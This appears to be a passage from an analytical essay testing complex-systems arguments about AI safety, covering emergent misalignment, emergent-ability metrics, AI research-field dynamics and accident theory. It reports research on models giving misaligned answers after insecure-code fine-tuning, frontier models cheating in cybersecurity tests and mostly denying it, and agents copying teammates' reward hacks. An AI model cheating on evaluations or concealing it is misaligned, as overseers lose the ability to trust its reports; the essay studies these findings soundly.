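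The best example since then is *emergent misalignment*. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had safety training and trained them on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security hole without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of humanity, but the resulting models also behaved badly on general questions. On a selected set of questions, the altered GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

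*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that in the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples framed as educational. Betley and colleagues had to run the experiment to learn this, because an engineer could know the network's layout and training procedure perfectly and still have no reason to expect that one set of insecure programs would spoil the model's general behaviour while another would not.

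*Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the result as narrow training eroding the model's existing safety training. If that is right, the failure is less mysterious than it first seemed, and similar failures should be easier to foresee. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA. Someone who knew about the insecure-code experiment could have guessed this. The maxim may therefore apply mostly to the first time a failure is seen.

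There are also counterexamples. Kaiming He and colleagues worked out on paper why a 30-layer network would fail to learn from certain starting weights. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Both failures follow from the structure, but they concern what a network is unable to do, and safety researchers worry more about what a capable network will choose to do. The word "ordinarily" in Gall's maxim also allows for exceptions, which makes the maxim more sensible and harder to refute.

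Testing has limits too, because it can miss cheating. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of models on the hacking benchmark Cybench, one of which found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs. Anthropic had reported near-perfect scores for one model without auditing them for cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it examined breaking the rules in cybersecurity exercises, and that only a minority admitted it when questioned. A test that records only the final answer would have counted those runs as successes.

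### Do larger models behave differently?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022), published one month after the essay, gave Gall's fourth maxim its best-known support. The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. This definition compares a large system with a small one, whereas the usual definition of emergence compares a whole with its parts.

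Three-digit addition is the standard example of an ability that improves abruptly as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Over the same range, the loss fell smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. In their comparison, a single task is like the particular day because it is a very small part of what a model does.

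The smooth fall in the loss is evidence against the maxim. Wei and colleagues note that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, a very clear case of a large system continuing the trend of the small one. The maxim is therefore false as a universal statement, and the dispute is about particular abilities.

In one of these cases, the maxim would have given a better prediction than the experts did. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that the network's architecture or training objective was to blame and suggested trying a different design. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general kind, which did better than chance without the proposed changes.

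In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. Then the probability p that a model gets one token right (a token is a word or a piece of one) rises smoothly as well. They used the illustration

p = exp(−(N/c)ᵅ),

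where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If a test counts an answer only when all L of its tokens are right, and mistakes are independent, the accuracy is about pᴸ. If the test counts the number of wrong tokens, the result is about L(1 − p). The first quantity can stay near zero for a long time and then shoot up, while the second improves gradually.

The sudden leap in GPT-3's addition scores mostly disappears when accuracy is estimated per digit. If every answer had three digits, with one token for each, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers would correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The last step still looks large, but it comes from a thirteenfold increase in model size, while the step before it comes from roughly a doubling. This is only a rough estimate, because many of the answers have four digits and mistakes on different digits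 are not really independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two other arithmetic tasks. When they scored each answer by how many tokens had to change to correct it, GPT-3's progress became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the correct option first. The researchers also produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

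Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. Others have since objected to the smoother metrics. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of wrong tokens was a poor guide to how often a model got the whole word right.

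This second objection seems more important for safety. A program for breaking into a computer usually has to work from start to finish, so the all-or-nothing metric may be the one people care about. A smooth metric would help a great deal if it let developers forecast when the all-or-nothing score will rise, but much less if it only showed gradual progress after the fact.

Some jumps also remain after the change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at intermediate points in their training. Performance began to climb once the loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted correct answers or measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. However, Berti and colleagues describe a statistical study of public leaderboards by Sun and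 Wang, which covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition across the whole population of models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. When researchers train the same network many times from different random starting weights, the runs can fall into two groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't. According to Berti and colleagues, some of the experiments used 200–250 small networks at each size. The chance of a run learning the task rose smoothly with size. A graph with one run per size may therefore show a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on chance. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous metric.

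A company that trains its largest model only once sees one of these outcomes, so it could have a good idea of the odds and still be surprised by the model it gets. So I think the metric explains many but not all of the original jumps, and that the fourth maxim is right in a modest sense, because some abilities do not follow the trend people expect from earlier models.

### A stricter test of emergence

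Complexity researchers criticize the whole dispute on different grounds. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for using "emergence" only in its strict sense, which requires a simpler description that predicts how the whole system behaves. Such a description need not appear abruptly, and neither a sudden jump nor an observer's surprise is enough to show emergence.

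They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more components produces a new internal organisation, which a simpler description can capture.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation needs a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them.
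4. **Novel bases.** It finds new building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalisation.** Abilities that come from one task help with others.

They also distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In *knowledge-out* emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Silicon and oxygen atoms, for instance, form quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure. In *knowledge-in* emergence, the system takes in a lot of structure from its surroundings, as brains and economies do. Language models belong to this second category, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit a huge amount of human writing.

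Impressive behaviour is weak evidence of emergence in knowledge-in systems, because training may have copied the structure from the data piece by piece. A sudden improvement is also weak evidence, since an ordinary program can go from useless to useful when a programmer adds the last missing loop. To establish emergence, researchers have to look inside the network for the simpler description.

OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. Krakauer and colleagues counted this as a possible case of compression, with no increase in scale involved. But another study found that the representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues thought the evidence that the network relied on it was weak. They concluded that claims of emergence in language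 models were provocative but incomplete.

They reached that conclusion in September 2025, and some later research on neurons may help fill the gap. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a language model have one main function, those functions could be something like the internal alphabet described in the fourth condition. Researchers would still need to show that a small set of them predicts what the model does. Berti and colleagues use much the same standard and say that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

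Other writers define emergence more broadly. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, notes that nobody has established that unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent and that disputes over metrics miss the point. By these definitions the abilities are surely emergent, since no single neuron can translate French. But that is true of every network that can translate French, so the definitions don't help predict which abilities the next model will have.

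Hendrycks and Woodside's essay treated emergence as a source of surprises, and so as a reason for caution. But in the strict sense used by Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes a system easier to describe and provides ways to control it, so it would be good news if language models turned out to be emergent in this sense.

### From small and safe to large and safe

Gall's fifth maxim is that a complex system that works has always evolved from a simple system that worked. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that making today's models safe was a top priority, because if people can't align a simple version of a system, they probably can't align the complex version either.

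It is unclear whether the maxim refers to the network itself or to its design and training methods. Developers usually start a new large language model from random weights, so the network does not grow out of a smaller one that worked, and the maxim looks false if applied to it. The design and training methods do come from earlier models, but nearly every technology builds on earlier work in this way, so it would be hard to find anything that contradicts this version of the maxim.

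It is also in tension with the fourth maxim. If a scaled-up system behaves differently from the original, the safety of the small system may not be evidence that the large one is safe. Hendrycks and Woodside saw this difficulty and answered that a safe simple system is roughly a necessary condition for a safe complex one, but not a sufficient one. In their view, developers should start with a system that works and scale it carefully, without assuming that it will stay safe.

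This is consistent, but it makes the pair of maxims very hard to refute. The fifth maxim explains cases where a safe small model leads to a safe large one, and the fourth explains cases where the large one is dangerous. Only a safe large model with unsafe predecessors would count against them, and there is some evidence of roughly that kind.

In the survey by Wei and colleagues, training on instructions, which teaches a model to do what users ask, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 100 billion. On a test of truthfulness, smaller versions of the model Gopher did no better than chance, while the version with 280 billion parameters scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. A developer who tried to make a small model follow instructions or answer truthfully before building a larger one might have given up too soon.

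These are not quite examples of safety, and other researchers soon got instruction training to work on smaller models of a different design. Still, they suggest that some of a model's safety may depend on its capability. If so, failing to align a simple model is weaker evidence about a complex one than Hendrycks and Woodside thought.

### Steinhardt's design lessons

A maxim too vague to serve as a prediction can still suggest a useful precaution. In 2023 Steinhardt, with some help from GPT-4, turned the comparison with other complex adaptive systems into advice for developers. One suggestion was to limit models' aims, as financial regulation limits the damage a single bad bank can do. Developers could train a model to stop pursuing each of a variety of goals after a certain point, in the hope that it would learn to have limited aims in general.

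Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this on a leading model. Kouremetis tested a weaker version, with limits in the instructions instead of the training, and the limits reduced cheating but did not end it. Gray Swan's figures show that some agents almost always stay within bounds on ordinary tasks, but not whether training in limited aims contributed to this.

Steinhardt also recommended diversity among AI models. Companies tend to deploy many copies of one model or of closely related models, which are likely to share the same faults. If models differed more, some of them might act to stop another that had picked up unwanted goals. He admitted that competition among AI systems with different goals might instead make the whole population behave worse.

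The value of diversity depends on whether models fail in different situations. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they miss them independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. The evidence on cheating is mixed. Gray Swan found large differences between models, while all but one of Kouremetis's 22 models cheated under the ordinary instructions. Neither result shows how often two models fail in the same situation.

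Steinhardt's warning about positive feedback loops has come closest to being properly tested. He worried mainly about loops that rapidly improve a model's capabilities or shift its goals. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a simpler loop, in which agents see one another's work and copy the cheating in it. Its 17 experiments used six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents.

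Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an *accepted* cheat cheated themselves. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. These results give reason to doubt that other AI systems will restrain one that misbehaves. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a different task with an empty record, 70% also cheated there, compared with 32% of agents that had only seen an empty record.

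In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Whether cheating spreads or dies out depends on how many agents each cheater reaches. As a rough guide, suppose each cheater exposes k agents that no other cheater has exposed, and 44% of them copy it. Each cheater then leads to 0.44k more on average. Cheating eventually fades if this number is below 1, as with k = 2 (0.88), and spreads if it is above 1, as with k = 3 (1.32). This estimate simplifies real networks, where neighbours overlap and some agents would have cheated anyway.

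The loop should weaken if agents see less of each other's work, or if rejected submissions are deleted from the shared record instead of labelled. Neither change would stop cheating from starting. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

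## The AI research field as a complex adaptive system

Researchers see what wins approval and copy it, as the agents in Vaid's experiments do. This behaviour is a good reason to call the AI research field a complex system, even if neural networks turn out to be simpler than they look. Hendrycks and Woodside stated as a premise that the field is a complex system, but did not argue for it. An earlier essay in their series describes how machine-learning research works and contains much of the material such an argument would need.

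### The parts of the field and what they respond to

| Part | What it responds to | How it affects the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Jobs, citations, and the equipment they can use | They supply methods, reviews and staff |
| Companies and university laboratories | Rivals' results, revenue and grants | They decide which projects get computing power |
| Funders and investors | Visible successes | They decide who can grow |
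| Conferences | The number and kind of papers that people submit | They decide which papers help a career |
| Benchmarks (standard tests) | Rising scores, which lead their makers to write harder ones | They define what counts as progress |
| Chip makers | Orders from AI companies | They limit the size of experiments |

The field meets Holland's four requirements more easily than a neural network does. Researchers and companies act at the same time and signal to each other through papers, test scores and job offers, and what they do next depends on those signals. Methods serve as reusable building blocks. The transformer, for example, began in language processing and is now used for images too. People also change how they work to do better. Unlike the weights in a network, they have goals of their own, so the main objection to comparing networks with economies doesn't apply to the field.

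Some of the feedback loops between these parts amplify change. An impressive model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys chips that make a better model possible. Other loops dampen change. As scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, further small gains attract little attention, and researchers move on to a harder test.

A loop can also draw in something that was once outside it. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* points out that graphics processors, which speed up computer games, happened to make deep learning cheap. Without them, other AI techniques might have prevailed. AI researchers had little influence on the supply of chips then, but they have more now. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

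The field's boundary is partly a matter of choice. *The games we play* (Birhane and Sumpter, 2022) argues that a complex system has no natural boundary, so the observer has to draw one. The table leaves out governments, users and power companies, but someone with a different question would include them. Birhane and Sumpter also call complex systems incompressible, meaning that no accurate description of one can be simpler than the system. This is hard to reconcile with the strict sense of emergence, in which a simpler description predicts the whole. But they accept that partial models are useful. In one of their examples, bookmakers treat the goals in a football match as independent random events, estimate only how good the teams are, and still do better than their customers.

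The AI research field used to resemble what Herbert Simon called a nearly decomposable system. Computer vision, language processing and robotics had their own methods and conferences, so a change in one took a long time to reach the others. By 2022, vision researchers were adopting transformers and other ideas from language processing, and some models handled both text and images. This makes the field harder to study one subfield at a time than it was in 2010.

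### Early success attracts more success

In preferential attachment, newcomers tend to join whatever is already large. Hendrycks and Woodside described this process in research, where a graduate student with one successful paper, perhaps a lucky one, gets better supervisors, more computing power and more capable colleagues, all of which help with the next paper.

In the simplest model, each newcomer joins laboratory i with probability

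P(i) = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + …),

where nᵢ is the number of people already there. Suppose two equally good laboratories, A and B, start with one researcher each. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If she chooses A, it has two of the three researchers, so the next newcomer joins A with probability 2/3. If he does, the probability for the one after him is 3/4.

After ten newcomers, every division of the twelve researchers from 1–11 to 11–1 is equally likely, so there is a 6 in 11 chance, or 55%, that one laboratory has at least nine of the twelve. If each newcomer had chosen a laboratory by coin toss instead, the chance would have been about 11%.

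Citations are very unevenly distributed. Hendrycks and Woodside looked at 5,155 papers from leading conferences in 2016 and found that the top 1% had received 52.7% of the citations, while the bottom half had received 2.8%. This fits preferential attachment, but it would also fit a field in which a few researchers are much better than the rest. They also compared the citations that researchers received for papers from 2016–17 with those for their papers from 2018–20. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale, so the earlier figure accounts for about 30% of the variation in the later one. Either lasting talent or early luck that brought money and students would produce such a correlation.

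The process certainly has plenty of luck to amplify. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submitted papers. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from purely random decisions.

In the model, the field is also easiest to influence while it has few researchers, because each laboratory keeps its current share of researchers on average. One extra person at the start raises A's expected share from 50% to 67%, but only to 50.5% if both laboratories already have 50 people. A new research topic may therefore be a lever point of the kind Holland described, at least for someone who can tell which small topics will grow.

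### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

Hendrycks and Woodside thought that a good benchmark could redirect a lot of research effort, because it turns a vague problem into a score that anyone can try to improve. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, drove computer vision research for years. Researchers kept using it because methods that did well on it usually did well on other tasks too. Once most papers report a score on some benchmark, reviewers come to expect new papers to report one.

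*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers use datasets, says that benchmarks set the goals of machine-learning communities. It also collects complaints that researchers neglect careful experiments because they focus almost entirely on scores, and suggestions that they also report measures such as energy use and fairness.

AI researchers often reuse baselines, the existing methods they compare their own work with. *AgentExpt* (2025) describes a database of 108,825 AI papers and the datasets and baselines they used. The reuse rate for baselines has stayed above 70% in recent years and has sometimes passed 85%. This doesn't show that researchers concentrate on a few baselines, since the rate would also be high if they spread themselves evenly over thousands of old methods.

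There is better evidence of concentration in particular areas. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined 270 datasets for testing programs that suggest films or products. Researchers use a few of these datasets repeatedly and many others only occasionally. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied machine learning more broadly and found that between 2015 and 2020, researchers working on a given task increasingly used the same few datasets.

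The range of research topics may have narrowed as well. One measure of diversity is the probability that two papers picked at random are about different topics. With four equally popular topics, this probability is 75%. If one topic grows to 70% of the papers and the others shrink to 10% each, it falls to 48%.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger and colleagues (2020) applied several measures of diversity to the abstracts of about 100,000 AI papers, selected from 1.8 million articles on the preprint site arXiv. Diversity rose from the late 2000s, then levelled off in the mid-2010s and perhaps began to fall, although the number of papers was growing fast. The result held when they changed how they identified AI papers and sorted them into topics. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities, even after allowing for how much each published, and their papers were cited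 more than others on the same topics. The most prestigious American universities, which collaborate most with companies, had profiles similar to those of the companies.

The OECD essay acknowledges that Klinger and colleagues could see only published work and could not show that companies caused the narrowing. Concentrating on deep learning may also have saved researchers years of work on dead ends. The papers in the study stop in 2020, before ChatGPT, and developments since then make deep learning look like a better bet for building capable systems. They don't resolve the essay's concern about resilience, because a field that has dropped the alternatives will have little to fall back on if deep learning turns out to have a serious defect.

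Scientists who use AI as a tool may face a similar problem. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a reduction of about 5% in the range of topics studied. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the first two figures do not show that AI caused the increase in papers and citations. Still, they give each scientist a reason to use AI, even though its use leaves science as a whole a little narrower.

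### Creative destruction

In machine learning, a much better method sometimes replaces the old ones within a few years, even though preferential attachment and shared benchmarks might be expected to keep a field from changing. Hendrycks and Woodside called this creative destruction. Few computer vision techniques from before AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, have any influence now. The same is true of language techniques from before BERT, a Google model from 2018. Some universities fell behind because they had hired professors for their skill with the older methods.

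Hendrycks and Woodside advised building things that outlast any particular method. They reasoned that a safety technique invented in the late 2000s would almost certainly be useless today, but a good dataset from that time might still be in use, and a larger group of safety researchers would have trained more researchers.

A research field's methods can change much more than its performance does. In object detection, where a program has to find and label the things in a picture, deep learning replaced the older techniques, but performance kept improving along the existing trend. People watching the scores might therefore have missed the change in methods, much as a smooth fall in a language model's loss can hide sudden gains on particular tasks.

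In 2022 they expected the next major change to come in reinforcement learning, and warned that it could make safety methods designed for that area obsolete. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020, recalls a team there building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents were to develop intelligence by hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. The 2022 prediction was about half right, because the leading companies turned to language models and applied reinforcement learning to those.

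One safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of building chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the first model for outputs that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI began in 2017 by using the method to train simple behaviour in toy environments.

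### AI that does AI research

A newer feedback loop involves the models themselves. If models help researchers build better models, and those help even more, progress could accelerate without extra people or money. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

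If coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI does all of it instantly, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so it goes only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. The researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean.

For the loop to accelerate progress, researchers' speed must also grow faster than the work required. Suppose each generation of models makes researchers 10% faster, but the next generation takes 10% more work to build. Development times then stay the same, and progress looks steady even though the loop is operating. If each generation made researchers 20% faster while the work still grew by 10%, development times would shrink by about 8% per generation. Steady progress could therefore mean either that AI contributes little to research or that its contribution offsets the rising difficulty.

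In late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This and the earlier statement can both be true if AI now does a large share of the work needed to keep up the usual pace. This feedback may also have strengthened during the autumn. An executive's remark in an interview is weak evidence either way.

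Anthropic has been trying to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ngo objects that a model that is good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more capable, and expects this work to speed up the loop of AI improving AI far more than its supporters think.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

That objection is part of a longer complaint about *capabilities externalities*, gains in general AI ability that safety research produces as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to avoid them and thought more than a dozen lines of research could easily do so. But according to Ngo, who later also worked at OpenAI, people who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal over the past decade to start the race they feared, at all three leading companies.

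At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up language models and argued that safety research needed stronger models to work on. OpenAI's WebGPT project let a model browse the internet, and its supporters presented it as a way to make models more honest. ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code. At DeepMind, senior staff paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues to take them seriously. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment, and that assistant was a forerunner of Claude.

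Ngo complains that almost any work on AI could pass as safety research if someone told a clever enough story about its effects, and that colleagues were too polite or too ambitious to object. Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, and has withdrawn the charge that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an important paper after seeing evidence against it.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work on RLHF. He argued that researchers need to try the basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods of supervision use the same machinery. He also thought the side effects were small, because training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF before long. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful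 AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka commented under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano answered that this increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would have three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI, and saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies.

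Ngo finds Christiano's defence suspect because it omits an inconvenient result. OpenAI's graders preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. A colleague pointed out that the RLHF model had been trained to suit graders' tastes, and Ngo accepted that its true advantage could be much smaller.

Much of the disagreement is about feedback. Christiano thought that holding back would create an *overhang*. Computing power would keep growing while people underestimated AI, and when they realized this, progress would be faster and more abrupt than if it had started earlier. This is a dampening loop, because it partly cancels any attempt to slow down. Ngo describes an amplifying loop, in which early advances attract money and speed up later ones. The surge in AI investment supports Ngo, since it shows that the supply of computing power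 responds to progress.

This doesn't settle the matter, however. Another commenter pointed out that the overhang argument was about how many months people will have to work with nearly dangerous models before dangerous ones appear, not about when dangerous AI arrives. An earlier start could bring that date forward and still lengthen the period before it. Nobody can test whether RLHF had this effect, because the decade can't be rerun without it.

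Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, conceded in the replies that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more commercially valuable, but wanted the benefits counted too. Marks argued that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that people can still follow much of their reasoning because it is written out in ordinary language. Marks also thought that forbidding researchers to ask questions about capabilities would lead to bad science. The reply is reasonable, though Marks has an obvious interest in it as an employee of one of the companies under criticism.

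Benchmark measurements give Ngo's side some support. A researcher who worked on *Safetywashing*, an earlier study of this problem, reported in the same discussion that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with models' general ability. These included tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences. Progress on such a benchmark may be progress on safety, but ordinary work on capabilities would have produced much of it anyway. Avoiding externalities appears to be possible but to require more care than Hendrycks and Woodside suggested.

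The field also rewards researchers who take less care. Jan Kulveit, who works on the alignment of complex systems in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 his group discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable and decided not to publish any of them. They got almost no credit, since nobody notices an unwritten paper, and for some years the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A rival group with fewer scruples could have grown by publishing the same ideas. Preferential attachment would then have given it more influence over what counts as safety research, even if everyone in it was honest.

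### A system with few centres

Individual people can change the direction of AI research, unlike a flock of starlings, which has no leader and goes the same way if any one bird is removed. Ngo's history shows this, since it is mostly about the decisions of a handful of people. Ngo quotes an account by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in which Irving's arrival was enough to tip the balance at DeepMind.

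Preferential attachment tends to produce centres like these, and a network with a few large centres is vulnerable to losing them. An airline can lose a small airport at random without much trouble, but closing its two biggest hubs would strand most of its passengers. Similarly, a rule that binds a few leading companies, or the firms that supply their chips, could change the course of AI development more than many small improvements elsewhere. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants international agreements to restrict computing power through the supply chain for this sort of reason. Such a targeted intervention is compatible with the premise that the field is complex.

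The field's central companies and people are easy to identify but harder to influence. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so one company's restraint did not prevent the race. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but much of the staff took his side and he was back within days. Action that applies to all the leading companies at once is more likely to work than action against one company or executive, because it leaves no rival ready to take the place of whoever stops.

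## From many causes to no single solution

Hendrycks and Woodside's third premise is that no single intervention can make AI safe, because outcomes in complex systems have many interacting causes. A rule that binds every leading AI company would be a single intervention. Accident researchers have good evidence that serious accidents usually have many causes. But the claim that such accidents have no single remedy needs a further argument, and Hendrycks and Woodside said little about that step.

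### Chains of events

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. A valve sticks, the pressure rises, an operator misreads a dial, and a tank bursts. To prevent a repeat, they break the chain, perhaps by fitting a better valve, or a second valve so that both would have to stick. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) accepts that this works well for fairly simple systems and for accidents that begin with a broken part.

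A chain of events has no natural beginning. An investigator can always ask what led to the first event, so the "root cause" is the event at which the investigator stops asking. People who want to assign blame tend to stop at the first person they can hold responsible.

In 1995, for example, an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilot meant to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed R into the flight computer, but R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for this mistake. The captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot. The printed chart used R for Rozo, although the computer did not. The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, and the airline had not taught its pilots about duplicate names. Each explanation accounts for the event completely,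 so an investigator's choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

Removing the root cause may also achieve very little. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A maintenance worker had left out a metal disk while washing pipes. But the company had already turned off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. A similar leak the year before had done much less harm. Leveson concludes that even if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would eventually have triggered an accident.

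### Complexity and tight coupling

According to *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, some accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures in different parts can combine in ways that neither the designers nor the operators expect. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next because the system has little slack and nobody has time to step in.

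| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power plant |

A fault in the middle of an assembly line does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A dam is also easy to understand, but when part of it gives way, nobody can isolate the damage. Universities are full of unexpected interactions, but if a teacher is absent, a colleague can take the class.

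Nuclear plants have both properties. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, four things went wrong at once. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the four produced misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

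Perrow thought that such "system accidents" were rare and that most accidents came from ordinary, preventable failures. Perrow also put most of the disasters that are supposed to support the theory in the ordinary category, including Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl, because people there had made large, avoidable mistakes.

AI systems vary widely in how tightly coupled they are. A company that can withdraw a chatbot update within a day has plenty of slack, at least for mistakes that cause harm slowly, while a group of AI agents that act on one another's output within seconds has much less.

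### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a control problem. A system has to stay within limits, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Controllers, which may be programs, operators, managers or regulators, act to keep it there. They rely on a model of the system's current state and on feedback that keeps the model accurate. If the model is wrong, an accident can happen even though every part works as its designers intended.

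This happened in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst in a reactor and were warming it up with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, but it did, and the reaction gave off gas. Meanwhile the liquid in another vessel rose too high. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Although the protection system and the relief valves worked as designed, the pressure rose faster than the valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

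The operators had turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was starting too slowly. They had no training in startups, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst was safe to use with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

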